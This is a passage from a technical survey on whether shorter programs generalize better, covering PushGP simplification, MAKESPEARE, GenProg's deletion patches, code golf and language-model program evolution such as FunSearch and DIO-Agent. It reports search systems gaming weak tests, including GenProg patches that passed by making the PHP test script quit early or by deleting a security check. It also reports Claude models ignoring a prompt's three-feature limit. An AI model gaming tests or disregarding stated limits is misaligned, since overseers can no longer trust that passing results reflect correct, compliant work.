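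They simplified every program with five methods. One was the original procedure, and the other four shortened the program by switching off genes in the linear list from which PushGP builds it. Some of these four could also switch genes back on, in case an early deletion had blocked better ones. Some could replace an instruction with one that does nothing. This is useful because a Push program sometimes counts the instructions still waiting to run and uses the total as a constant. Replacing an instruction, unlike deleting it, keeps that total the same.

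Each method simplified each program 100 times, which produced about 450,000 shortened programs. On most exercises, the average program shrank to half its original size or less. These were the results on the held-out cases:

| Original program | General after simplification | Not general after simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Not general | 53,787 (34%) | 102,617 (66%) |
| General | 289,265 (98.7%) | 3,735 (1.3%) |

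Out of 100 programs that pass the fitness cases, 65 are general before simplification. Simplification makes about 12 of the other 35 general and breaks about one of the 65. Helmuth and colleagues recommend that PushGP users always simplify their final programs. This is sensible because users don't know whether a program is general, and simplifying it is much more likely to help than to hurt.

The sample is smaller than the 450,000 results suggest, because they come from about 900 programs that contributed 500 each. Counted by program, the table is equivalent to about 108 of 313 faulty programs becoming general and seven or eight of 586 general programs becoming faulty. Nine of the 24 exercises supplied 82% of the programs, so the overall percentages mostly describe those nine. But Helmuth and colleagues also ranked the methods on each exercise separately, which gives every exercise the same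 weight, and all five methods did significantly better than leaving the programs alone. Every method improved generalization or made no difference on every exercise but one, and the gain was as much as 25% on the median exercise.

Some exercises left a lot of room for improvement. In the original runs, 60 programs passed all the fitness cases for deciding whether three strings are in order of length, but only seven generalized. That exercise requires a yes-or-no answer, which a wrong program can often get right by chance. Helmuth and Spector noted that all five exercises they scored simply as right or wrong were among the ten with the most programs that passed the fitness cases without generalizing.

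### Is shortness the cause?

This experiment avoids most of the problems with earlier ones. Simplification began only after the search ended, so a better search can't explain the improvement, as it can with a size penalty. Each program was compared with its own unsimplified version, so the difficulty of the task and the luck of the run were the same for both. The held-out cases weren't used to decide which deletions to keep. The result is therefore strong evidence that simplification itself makes programs more general.

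It is weaker evidence that shortness causes the benefit, because removing code also changes what a program does on inputs unlike the fitness cases. To separate these effects, an experimenter could replace random instructions with other random instructions, keeping the length constant and accepting only changes that leave every error the same. If this repaired just as many programs, shortness would not explain the benefit. Replacing instructions with ones that do nothing is close to this test, but the methods that did so also deleted code.

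Random replacements might do worse than deletion, because the new code would be just as untested as the old and could break general programs as well as repair faulty ones. Deletion broke very few general programs. But Webb got better predictions from the opposite change, grafting extra questions onto decision trees where nearby examples supported them. Both results make sense if generalization depends on whether the data support the code that handles new inputs, since deletion can remove unsupported code and grafting can add supported code.

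The counting theorem does little to explain the size of the gain. The smallest solution to the median exercise had ten instructions, chosen from a set of 75, and there were 100 fitness cases. Even ignoring the parentheses, the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 46%, yet the program made no errors on 1,000 held-out cases. For a program of 25 instructions, the bound exceeds 100%. The theorem also assumes that all the fitness cases are drawn at random, but Helmuth and Spector mixed random cases with hand-picked ones.

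### When smaller programs did no better

If shortness itself were responsible, one might expect the method that shortened programs most to improve them most. It didn't. These are the average ranks across the exercises, where 1 is the smallest program or the best generalization:

| Method | Rank for size | Rank for generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 1.87 | 3.67 |
| Switch genes off and on, or make them do nothing | 2.13 | 2.73 |
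| Switch genes off and on | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Switch genes off, or make them do nothing | 3.60 | 3.29 |
| Switch genes off | 4.60 | 3.33 |
| No simplification | 6.00 | 4.96 |

The original procedure produced the smallest programs of the five methods, but they generalized worst. The differences in generalization weren't statistically significant, so this isn't evidence that the extra shrinking did harm. Helmuth and colleagues suspect that these programs were smallest because the original procedure can remove superfluous parentheses, which the other methods can't. Parentheses count towards program size, but removing superfluous ones doesn't remove any code that could overfit. Among the other four methods, the smaller a method's programs were, the better they generalized, as one would expect if deleting more instructions helped, but these differences in generalization are also small.

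The exception was Double Letters, in which a program has to print a string with every letter doubled and every exclamation mark tripled. Only six programs had passed its fitness cases. Five of them stayed general however they were simplified. The sixth stayed general in only 37 of 100 attempts with the original procedure, and in 45 of 100 with the method that only switches genes off. The fitness cases must have left some necessary part of that program untested. With so few programs, this one was enough to lower the average for the exercise, but a user who had evolved it would have been better off not simplifying it.

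Helmuth and colleagues also found that faulty programs that ended up with a size below about 25 after shrinking were much more likely to have become general than those that stayed large. They describe this as "a correlation, if not causation". The evidence for causation is even weaker than that phrase suggests, because they combined all the exercises, and the exercises differ in how long a correct program has to be. The five exercises with the worst generalization were among those with the largest simplified programs.

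One exercise requires the word "small" if a number is below 1,000, "large" if it is 2,000 or more, and nothing for numbers in between. The smallest solution that Helmuth and Spector found had 27 instructions. Of the 33 programs that passed the fitness cases, 28 weren't general. Nearly all simplified programs for this exercise will be above the dividing line between small and large programs, whether or not they generalize. Finding the last zero in a list takes as few as five instructions. Combining the two exercises therefore makes small programs look more general, much as differences in difficulty may have done with Kinnear's sorting programs.

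Within a single exercise, size may also be a symptom of poor generalization rather than its cause. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that the large programs consist of many ad hoc pieces that each fit particular cases. The procedure can't delete these pieces because the program would then fail some of the fitness cases. A program that stays long is then more likely to be made of such pieces, so its final size is a useful warning that it may fail on new cases.

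They also note limits on how far the results apply. PushGP doesn't show the steady growth typical of tree-based GP, so the code they removed isn't bloat in the usual sense. The exercises also have exact answers, unlike regression on noisy data, where some training error is a good sign. The procedure would be hard to use with many kinds of trees, though they expect it to work in systems where a user can remove single instructions without breaking the program.

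### Short programs with loops

Rosin (2019), in *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs*, found a similar pattern with a different search method. Instead of breeding a population, the system, MAKESPEARE, repeatedly makes small random changes to one 32-instruction program, written in a simplified version of the language that processors run. A program gets one point for each correct number in its output. It gets a simplicity bonus of one point for each instruction that does no work, but only if all its outputs are correct. The search therefore never loses a correct answer on the fitness cases to save an instruction, and it keeps simplifying after it finds a program that passes.

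MAKESPEARE solved 18 of 19 problems in this language, among them merging sorted lists and finding integer square roots. The held-out tests were often much harder than the fitness cases. Many of the problems used lists of up to 21 numbers during the search and lists of up to 2,001 afterwards. These are the shares of programs that were fully correct on the held-out cases, averaged over the 18 problems:

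| Programs that passed the fitness cases | General |
|---|---|
| All that the search accepted during a run | 79.9% |
| The final, simplest program from each run | 84.3% |
| Final programs from the runs that reached the smallest size | 100% |

The rise from 79.9% to 84.3% comes from comparing programs within the same runs, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain it. The trend went the other way on one problem. The Push experiment gives more direct evidence that shortening causes the improvement, because in these runs the search replaced and rearranged instructions as well as removing them between the first passing program and the last. Measuring how much the simplicity bonus contributed would require comparison runs that continued for as long without it.

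The 100% comes from selection. Rosin made many runs on each problem, usually 100, and kept only those whose final program matched the shortest length found in any run. On the merging problem, about 18 runs ended in a program that passed the fitness cases, and 13 of those programs were general. Keeping only the shortest discarded all five that were not. Since no program was changed, this supports the claim that short passing programs are more often general, but doesn't show that shortening a program makes it general.

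Luck is an unlikely explanation. If size were unrelated to generality and Rosin had picked one final program at random for each problem, the chance that all 18 were general would be at most 0.843^18, or about 5%. The comparison is also fairer than the one between large and small Push programs, because it uses the shortest programs for each problem separately.

But one of the 18 successes depended on a change to the test. In the fast-sorting problem, programs had to sort a list of *n* numbers within a time limit proportional to *n* log *n*. Several programs met the limit on the fitness cases, but none met it on held-out lists of up to 100,001 numbers. Rosin then relaxed the limit for the held-out test to *n*^(5/3), and the shortest program passed. That program was comb sort, a known fast sorting method.

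Reaching the smallest size can also take a lot of computing, because the total includes all the runs that don't reach it. Rosin suggests testing the passing programs on a separate set of cases instead, but didn't try it.

### Later studies

PushGP researchers have since made simplification a routine step, so their results no longer test whether it helps. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (2019) describes simplifying every solution before the held-out test and cites the 2017 result as the reason. Helmuth and Kelly did the same in *PSB2* (2021) on 25 new, harder exercises, of which PushGP solved 13. Across all the exercises, about 284 programs passed the fitness cases, and 256 of them (90%) were general after simplification.

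That is better than the 76% in the 2017 experiment, but the exercises were different and each had 200 fitness cases, more than most of the earlier ones. Helmuth and Kelly don't give the rate before simplification. On one exercise, about the distance a bouncing ball travels, both programs that passed the fitness cases still failed the held-out test after simplification.

Sobania (2021), in *On the Generalizability of Programs Synthesized by Grammar-Guided Genetic Programming*, provides more independent support for choosing short programs. Sobania evolved programs that had to follow a grammar, using seven exercises from Helmuth and Spector's collection. Lexicase selection often overfitted when there were only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, and on one such exercise it produced longer programs with more loops and conditions than other ways of choosing parents did. Generalization improved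 when Sobania let the runs continue after the first passing program and then took the smallest program that passed. Sobania measured size in several ways, including lines of code and number of nodes. Like Rosin's selection of the shortest programs, this method improves the user's choice without altering any program.

The nearest equivalent in regression is to shorten formulas during the search. *Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing* (2024) describes replacing parts of a formula with simpler parts that behave almost the same way. Averaged over 30 runs, the versions with simplification often had lower errors on unseen data than standard GP, though on one dataset, about yachts, simplifying from the top of the tree down did worse than not simplifying. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that error on unseen housing data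 rose when the search ran without simplification, which suggests overfitting. But these simplified formulas went on to breed, so part of the improvement may have come from a better search. The Push experiment ruled out that possibility by simplifying programs only after evolution had finished.

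## When the shortest program that passes is the wrong one

Suppose a user wants to evolve a program that sorts lists, but every list in the fitness cases is already in order. A program that returns its input unchanged passes every case. It is also shorter than any program that sorts, so a preference for short programs favours it. Simplifying a correct sorting program after evolution carries the same risk, because the procedure could delete all the sorting code and the program would still pass every case.

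A single list of ten different numbers in random order would almost certainly expose the mistake, while a thousand more sorted lists would not, since only about one in 3.6 million orderings of ten numbers is sorted.

### How many tests are enough

The shortest program that passes can be wrong if the tests miss its errors. Suppose one program is correct and a shorter one gives the wrong answer on 5% of inputs. A user who takes the shortest program that passes *m* random tests will get the wrong one whenever it passes them all, which has probability 0.95^m. That probability is 36% with 20 tests and 0.6% with 100.

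In this example, preferring short programs doubles the risk of getting the wrong one, compared with choosing at random between the programs that passed. If the correct program had been the shorter one, the same preference would have removed the risk. The user usually doesn't know in advance whether the correct program is the shorter one.

The Occam bound extends this calculation to many wrong programs at once, but it assumes that the tests and the future inputs come from the same source. When they don't, the number that matters is the share of tests, rather than of future inputs, on which the wrong program fails. These are the chances that a single wrong program passes:

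| Share of tests that would expose it | 20 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sorted lists belong in the last row, where more tests of the same kind don't help at all.

### Lookup tables

A size penalty works much better against memorization. A lookup table that stores each test with its answer passes any set of tests, but it gets longer with every new test. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, 2025) relies on this. It treats solving visual puzzles as a search for the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle collection with the solutions filled in, and a program that stored all the grids would be too long.

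This protection requires enough tests. Suppose a correct program takes 100 bytes, while a table takes 20 bytes plus another 20 for each test. With three tests the table is shorter, at 80 bytes, but with 100 tests it takes 2,020. In the sorting example, adding more sorted lists would also make a table longer, but the program that returns its input unchanged would stay the same length. A preference for short programs therefore discourages memorizing the tests but can encourage exploiting something all the tests have in common.

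### Repairing programs by deleting code

Automatic program repair provides real examples. A repair system takes a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and searches for a change that makes it pass them all. GenProg, an influential early system, searches with GP. It deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs, including the PHP interpreter and the image library libtiff.

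Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They ran the tests again, compared the outputs with the right ones, and wrote a new test to expose each wrong patch that still passed. A patch counted as a deletion if its effect was the same as removing one statement or block, or inserting one instruction to return or exit:

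| System | Patches checked | Passed all tests | Correct | Deletions, among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches fixed only two of the 105 bugs. Most of its patches hadn't passed the tests, but GenProg accepted them because the scripts that ran the tests were too lenient. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. The script for the PHP tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch could appear to pass by making the script quit early.

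Many of the patches that passed removed a feature that the tests barely covered. In libtiff, a check for numbers that were too large sometimes raised a false alarm. One test triggered the false alarm, but none tested whether the check caught real problems, so the repair systems removed the check. This reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run any code they chose. Another deletion left PHP unable to initialize elements of certain arrays to whole numbers.

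GenProg's score contained no size penalty, so these results don't show what a penalty would have done. Deletions were common for another reason. Most of the buggy programs failed only one test, so the score couldn't distinguish a nearly correct change from a useless one. Qi and colleagues argue that this could easily make the search random, and a single deletion is one of the easiest changes to find by chance. But if both a deletion and a longer, correct fix pass the tests, a rule that picks the shorter program will pick the deletion.

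Earlier researchers had asked why GenProg could fix bugs with simple patches when human programmers had used complex ones. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches were wrong and that the bugs required complex ones.

Kali was built to test how much deletion could achieve alone. It only removes functionality, by deleting a statement, making a condition always true or always false, or inserting an early return. It tries fewer than 1,700 changes per bug, while the other systems apparently had tens of thousands to choose from. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three. AE had matched it on both counts, while GenProg had found passing patches for 18 bugs and correct patches for two.

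Deletion is sometimes the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) notes that developers themselves removed an entire if-statement to fix a bug in a PHP function that compares parts of strings. But for 24 of the 27 bugs, Kali's passing patches were wrong. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) says Kali is not a repair technique and recommends using it to find weaknesses in test suites. A GP user can similarly check the fitness cases before a run by testing whether a program that does nothing passes them.

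In the Push experiment, deleting code that no fitness case needed repaired many more programs than it broke. One likely reason for the difference is where the code came from. Evolved code that has never affected a score has not been selected for being useful, whereas a programmer wrote libtiff's check for a purpose. The check was faulty but still did something valuable that no test measured, and a system that relies only on test results can't distinguish such code from junk.

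Better tests ruled out GenProg's wrong patches but didn't lead it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to expose those, it found none. One explanation is that GenProg couldn't generate the correct patches. SPR, a later system, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could generate only three of those patches. If the search can't generate a correct program, every program that passes the tests is wrong, so favoring shorter or longer ones can't help.

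### Patch size, behaviour and better tests

Wrong patches that pass the tests are still a significant problem for program repair, according to *ComPass* (2026). *High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) evaluated four systems, including GenProg, and found that only 13.8% to 41.6% of their patches passed every test in an independent set. Patches were better when the system had more tests, but the effect was extremely small.

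Which parts of the program the tests exercise may matter more. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) cites earlier findings that tests covering more of the program lead to better patches, and that overfitted patches often break features with few tests. This fits the calculation above, where extra tests help only if some would expose the wrong program.

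Some new tests can be created without anyone working out the right answers. Opad, a tool by Jinqiu Yang and colleagues, generates inputs automatically and checks for crashes and memory errors. It filtered out 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR. Other systems, such as Prophet, use information that the tests don't contain. Prophet learns what successful human patches look like and tries similar ones first. According to Qi and colleagues, it found correct patches for 14 of GenProg's 105 bugs.

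A preference for small changes in behaviour has had mixed results. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried a rule called MinImpact, which chooses the passing patch that changes the program's behaviour least on automatically generated inputs. It was good at avoiding patches that broke working behaviour. But for one bug that a Java version of GenProg had repaired correctly, MinImpact kept the correct patch in 17 of 30 runs and replaced it with a wrong one in the other 13. The wrong patch changed behaviour less because it was overfitted to some of the inputs that triggered the bug.

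This isn't evidence about code length, because the length of an edit doesn't determine how many inputs it affects. But a preference for short code has a similar weakness, because code that handles only some of the necessary cases is often shorter than code that handles them all.

### The shortest Python programs

In the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, people competed to write the shortest Python program for each of 400 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 collection. Each puzzle provides a few pairs of coloured grids, and the program has to turn the first grid of every pair into the second. The organizers hoped to collect concise programs "emphasizing robustness and simplicity" to serve as reference solutions (NeurIPS, *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship*).

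Most puzzles have only three to five examples, so few that a program could pass by storing the answers in a lookup table. Moffitt (2025) explains in *ARC-GEN* that the organizers expected many such programs because of their experience with similar contests. They generated 100,000 more examples, an average of 250 per puzzle, and accepted a program only if it got every example right. Moffitt thinks programs with stored answers are unlikely to be competitive under this rule because they would be extremely long.

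The contest can't show how often short programs fail on new cases, because the rule excluded any program that failed a generated example. But individual solutions show how a program can become shorter by relying on something that never varies in the tests. *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (Mao, 2025), which describes the work of the 19th-place team, gives two solutions to a puzzle in which a cyan shape on a black background has to move down one row and turn red. One is 152 bytes long, and the other is 47 bytes, which matched the shortest known at the time.

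The longer program looks for cyan cells and draws a red cell below each one. The shorter program moves the bottom row to the top and replaces every colour's number with its remainder after division by three. This gives the right result because black (0) stays black, cyan (8) becomes red (2), and the shape never touches the bottom row in the generated examples.

The two programs can disagree on other grids. If part of the shape were in the bottom row, the longer program would drop that part off the edge, while the shorter one would make it reappear at the top. If there were a green cell, whose number is 3, the longer program would normally leave it alone and the shorter one would erase it. The contest never presents such grids, so both programs are correct by its rules, and no number of further examples from the same generator would reveal the difference. But someone who wanted a program that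 moves cyan shapes on any grid would probably prefer the longer one.

Longer programs also relied on shortcuts. Mao's team used solutions from an earlier project, arc-dsl, some of them hundreds of lines long. Some of these solutions passed the original examples through what Mao calls "clever shortcuts" but failed on the generated ones. Mao also notes that some generated examples differed subtly from the original puzzles, so a program that failed on them didn't necessarily rely on a shortcut.

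## Programs evolved by language models: evidence for and against brevity

Many researchers now evolve programs with a language model in place of random mutation and crossover. Because the model has learned from a great deal of human code, its programs may generalize for reasons unrelated to length. Two experiments from 2026 seem to give conflicting evidence about brevity. In one, the programs that passed the examples but failed on held-out inputs were more than three times as long as those that succeeded. In the other, the more complicated programs generalized better. Neither experiment varied a length penalty by itself.

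### How a language model mutates a program

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches for new mathematical constructions and algorithms. The user supplies a scoring program and a solution with one important function left open. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of that function, labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, and adds the header of an empty version 2, which the language model completes. FunSearch runs the result and stores it with its score if it works. A search takes about a million of these steps. Because each prompt contains two parents, the model performs both crossover and mutation. Later systems, such as AlphaEvolve, ask the model for edits to an existing program.

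A language model tends to write code that resembles what people write, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that traditional GP has no such bias.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested which programs a language model tends to produce without selection. They had it mutate a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. The programs steered an agent around a grid with a few commands, conditions and loops. Across 150 such chains, with 50 wordings of the instruction, the median chain visited only about ten program structures, not counting substitutions such as left for right. Random subtree mutation visited about 143. The language model's chains visited an average of 1.7 structures when the prompt used the phrase "a small mutation" and 140 when it used "exploratory modifications".

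So the model produces some programs more often than others before selection has any effect. These may be programs with familiar structures rather than short programs. Gurkan and colleagues didn't study what the programs did when run.

Programs can grow or shrink when language models evolve them. *InferenceEvolve* (2026), which evolves methods for estimating causal effects, reports longer programs than the baselines on all four of its benchmarks. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that raising the number of model calls from 45 to 200 cut the code from 80 lines to 59, while the success rate of the evolved controllers rose from 40% to 70%. The longer search could have caused both changes, so this isn't evidence that shorter code worked better.

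Programs evolved by language models sometimes overfit, which a size penalty might prevent. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that on ALE, a benchmark with public scores and private tests, two of four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. But OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, uses source length to keep its archive varied rather than to favor short programs, according to *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). It sorts programs into length brackets, so long programs don't compete with short ones for a place in the archive.

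### FunSearch's preference for short parents

FunSearch does favour shorter programs as parents, but only among programs with identical results. It groups programs that have the same score on every input, then picks a group, with a higher chance for better scores. Length matters only within the group, where the chance of picking a program is proportional to

e^(−*r*/*T*), where *r* = (length − shortest length) / longest length

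Length is measured in characters, and *T* sets how strongly FunSearch favors shorter programs. At *T* = 1, it would pick a 400-character program over an 800-character one with the same scores about 62% of the time.

According to its paper, FunSearch favours shorter programs, but the printed formula has a sign error. It defines length as a negative number and then divides by another negative number, which would favour longer programs if taken literally.

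This is a softer version of the tie-break rule. Romera-Paredes and colleagues nevertheless say that FunSearch implicitly searches for solutions with low Kolmogorov complexity, and they believe this is key to its success on large problems. In one of their examples, a program of only a few lines generates a collection of 237,984 vectors.

This is a good argument for searching among programs instead of lists, but it doesn't compare short programs with long ones. It also has little to do with generalization, because the scoring program checks the finished collection directly, so a longer program that built the same collection would be just as correct.

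Romera-Paredes and colleagues did test generalization in another task. They used FunSearch to evolve a rule on problems of one size for packing items into bins as they arrive, then tried the rule on larger problems. On the largest of four standard sets, it used 2.5% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.9% for the usual "best fit" rule. This shows that the evolved rule generalizes, but testing whether the preference for short parents helped would require comparing these runs with runs that lacked it.

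### DIO-Agent and the simplest change

DIO-Agent puts much more pressure on programs to be simple. In *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) designed it to recover a program from examples of its inputs and outputs, with no description of the task. They built a benchmark of 125 tasks, each with eight visible examples and 15 held-out cases. On 115 of the tasks, a program succeeds only if it gets all 15 held-out cases right. The other ten involve images and allow partial credit.

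Eight examples are very few. If a user chose a single program in advance and it passed all eight, the counting argument would guarantee only that its error is at most 37%. The guarantee is even weaker for a program found by searching.

DIO-Agent starts with the easiest examples and adds harder ones in stages. Each stage begins with the best program from the one before. A program's score is

accuracy − 0.1 × complexity − 0.1 × memorization

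Dong and colleagues describe complexity as, for example, token length or running time. Tokens are the small pieces a language model divides text into. The memorization term measures how much of the examples appears in the code.

The complexity penalty may be quite weak. If the complexity term runs from 0 to 1, it can lower a program's score by at most 0.1, while each correct answer on the eight examples in the final stage adds 0.125. Complexity alone could then never outweigh a correct answer. Each answer adds more in earlier stages, which have fewer examples. The two penalties together could outweigh one correct answer but not two.

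The prompt adds a second kind of pressure by listing changes in order of preference, based on a rule of thumb that the programmer Robert Martin proposed for writing code test by test. The model should try returning a constant before using a variable, and add a condition before adding a loop. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose hidden rule is listing a number's prime factors. Returning an empty list is right for 1. Returning the number itself is right for 2 and 3 but wrong for 4. A condition that divides by 2 once handles 4 and 6 but fails on 8, which needs three divisions. Replacing the condition with a loop solves the task for every number.

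This order ranks code by kind rather than length. A chain of conditions that lists all eight answers comes before a loop, even though the chain is longer and useless on new inputs. The order therefore doesn't rule out such a chain, but the prompt also forbids lookup tables and exact matching of inputs.

Dong and colleagues compared DIO-Agent with AlphaEvolve and with versions of itself that lacked one component. All used the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2. The percentages convert to these numbers of solved tasks:

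| Version | Basic (62 tasks) | Algorithms (35) | Geometry (18) | Image score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIO-Agent | 38 | 25 | 11 | 40.67% | 58.63% |
| No simplest-first prompt | 38 | 24 | 9 | 35.33% | 53.80% |
| No error feedback | 37 | 25 | 9 | 37.33% | 54.61% |
| No stages | 35 | 22 | 9 | 36.00% | 51.33% |
| AlphaEvolve | 32 | 21 | 10 | 22.00% | 47.29% |

The average gives each of the four categories equal weight, so one geometry task counts more than three times as much as one basic task. Removing the simplest-first prompt lowered the average by almost five points, but only three fewer of the 115 non-image tasks were solved, a difference that could easily be luck. Dong and colleagues also treat the ban on lookup tables as part of the same component. If they removed both instructions together, lifting the ban could account for some of the loss.

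The larger gap between DIO-Agent and AlphaEvolve could have several causes, including DIO-Agent's stages and the detailed error reports it gives the model. The gap persisted with two other language models, where DIO-Agent averaged 55% and 57% against 47% for AlphaEvolve. DIO-Agent's correct programs were also shorter, averaging 112 tokens against 155 for AlphaEvolve's.

### Why the failed programs were long

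On the 115 tasks without images, 73 runs ended in a program that passed every held-out case and 42 didn't. Of those 42, 36 ended in a program that passed all the visible examples. So about 67% of the programs that passed the visible examples also passed the held-out cases, close to the 65% for Push programs before simplification. The programs that generalized averaged 249.8 characters, and the 36 that overfitted averaged 833.9.

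This is strong evidence that short passing programs generalize more often, but the averages combine types of task that differ widely. Two overfitted programs for tasks on bits and parity averaged 2,268 characters. The seven overfitted geometry programs averaged only 247, slightly less than the average for successful programs on all tasks, so a user couldn't have spotted them by comparing their length with that average.

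Difficulty can make programs both longer and less general, as it may have done in the Push and sorting experiments. Dong and colleagues tried to allow for this in a larger set of 804 runs. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of other methods, then calculated whether runs did better or worse than expected:

| Complexity from stage to stage | Runs | Success rate | Compared with expectation |
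|---|---|---|---|
| Fell steadily | 173 | 90.8% | +21 points |
| Stayed the same | 203 | 69.0% | −3 points |
| Rose, then fell | 148 | 61.5% | +5 points |
| Fell, then rose | 44 | 65.9% | +22 points |
| Rose steadily | 207 | 24.2% | −23 points |
| Mixed | 29 | 51.7% | 0 points |

Adjusting for difficulty narrows the gap between programs that shrank steadily and programs that grew steadily from 67 points to 44, so difficulty explains about a third of it. The remaining gap suggests that growth is a useful warning of overfitting. But programs that shrank and then grew did just as well, relative to expectation, as those that only shrank, so late growth isn't always a bad sign.

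The adjustment can't show that growth caused the failures. If DIO-Agent finds the right rule in the first stage, the harder examples need no new code, and both the score and the prompt encourage the model to tidy up the program. If it hasn't found the rule, the program fails on new examples at each stage, and the model adds patches. A program may therefore shrink because it is already correct. One program can shrink while another grows for this reason even when their tasks are equally difficult, or when they come from two runs on the same task.

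Dong and colleagues tested their method without the prompt, the stages or the error reports, but not without the complexity penalty, so their results don't show whether the penalty made any program generalize. An experiment that set the penalty's weight to zero and changed nothing else would test this, but it would need many runs. If the penalty raised the success rate from 60% to 65%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 13 runs per task with the penalty and 13 without, or somewhat fewer if the analysis compared results task by task.

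### Detectors that ignored a limit on complexity

Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, evolved programs to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce. Each program takes data, including the probability of each token, from a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) as it processes a short factual claim. The program returns one number for how doubtful the claim is.

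Seleznyov and colleagues scored each detector by ROC-AUC, the chance that it gives a false claim a higher number than a true one. Guessing gives 50%. Most runs lasted 500 rounds, with two new detectors per round scored on the training part of one dataset, PopQA. The researchers tested the best detectors on held-out PopQA claims and eight other datasets.

To encourage simplicity, the prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features." A feature here is a quantity calculated from the small model's data, such as the average probability of the tokens. The open model gpt-oss-120B stayed within this limit, but Anthropic's Claude models used 10 to 30 features, and their best detector combined 36. The Claude detectors still generalized better on average across the nine datasets.

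The request for three features wasn't parsimony pressure in the usual sense, because the score depended only on accuracy and didn't penalize detectors that exceeded the limit.

The difference in models also confounds the comparison, because Claude may have chosen better features than gpt-oss-120B or combined them better. Seleznyov and colleagues also selected the finalists differently, taking the top three from each Claude run but picking a varied set of gpt-oss detectors by hand. To isolate the effect of complexity, they could have rejected every Claude detector with more than three features, or let gpt-oss-120B use any number.

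They did measure complexity within each model's runs, by counting lines of code. Longer detectors consistently did better on held-out PopQA claims for only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The newer Opus 4.6 showed no such pattern. Even the two positive correlations don't show that removing lines from the best detector would make it worse, because a search that starts from a short program and improves it by adding features will produce longer and better programs as it goes.

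The advantage was also limited to one kind of task. Seleznyov and colleagues used the detectors to decide which of a model's answers to reject in tasks such as translation and summarization. Five Claude detectors scored between 53.7 and 54.5, while the simple method that most searches started from, based on the probability of the whole text, scored 54.4.

These results don't contradict those of Dong and colleagues, because extra code served a different purpose in each experiment. Most DIO-Agent tasks have an exact rule, often one to three lines long, so an 800-character program has probably missed it. No exact rule is known for telling true claims from false ones by their probabilities. Each feature gives weak evidence, and combining 30 of them can work better than relying on three. A single error also matters less in a detector, where one poor feature lowers the score slightly, than in a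 DIO-Agent program, which fails if one special case gives the wrong output on a held-out input.

DIO-Agent also had more opportunity to memorize. Its language model saw the examples and the cases that earlier programs got wrong, so it could write the answers into the code. The prompts for evolving detectors contained earlier programs and their overall scores but not the claims, so Claude could hardly write special cases for individual claims.

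### Knowledge as a prior over programs

Seleznyov and colleagues were surprised that detectors with so many features didn't overfit. They conjecture that the language model's prior knowledge and the selection of whole programs together act as a regularizer, which limits overfitting. They didn't test this, but some of their other results are relevant.

Seleznyov and colleagues kept the features from two Claude detectors and refitted the weights with logistic regression on the PopQA training data. If Claude's choice of weights had been preventing overfitting, the refitted detectors should have done worse on new data. On held-out PopQA claims, they did one or two points better. On the eight other datasets, refitting lowered the average by about 0.8 points for one detector and raised it by about 0.8 for the other. The researchers say that the evolved weights generalize slightly better to other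 datasets, but that is true of only one of the two detectors.

There may have been little overfitting to prevent. The best detector scored 84% on the PopQA training claims and 83% on the held-out ones. Seleznyov and colleagues drew about 1,800 claims from the training set for another analysis, so it has at least about 50 for each of the detector's 36 weights. Claude's knowledge could still have helped it choose features, which the refitted detectors shared. But when Seleznyov and colleagues added expert knowledge to the prompt for gpt-oss-120B, the score on held-out PopQA claims was 76.8%, compared with 78.7% without it.

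In principle, knowledge can do the same job as brevity. The counting argument doesn't require short programs to get the larger shares of the total risk δ. A user could instead allot the shares by the probability *q* that a language model gives each program before seeing any data. A program that passes *m* random tests then has an error of at most

(ln(1/*q*) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

If the model would write a particular 250-character program once in 1,000 attempts, passing 100 tests guarantees an error of at most 10%. The bound based on length, at seven bits per character, gives no guarantee for the same program. In effect, the language model defines a new code that gives likely programs short encodings, however many characters they contain.

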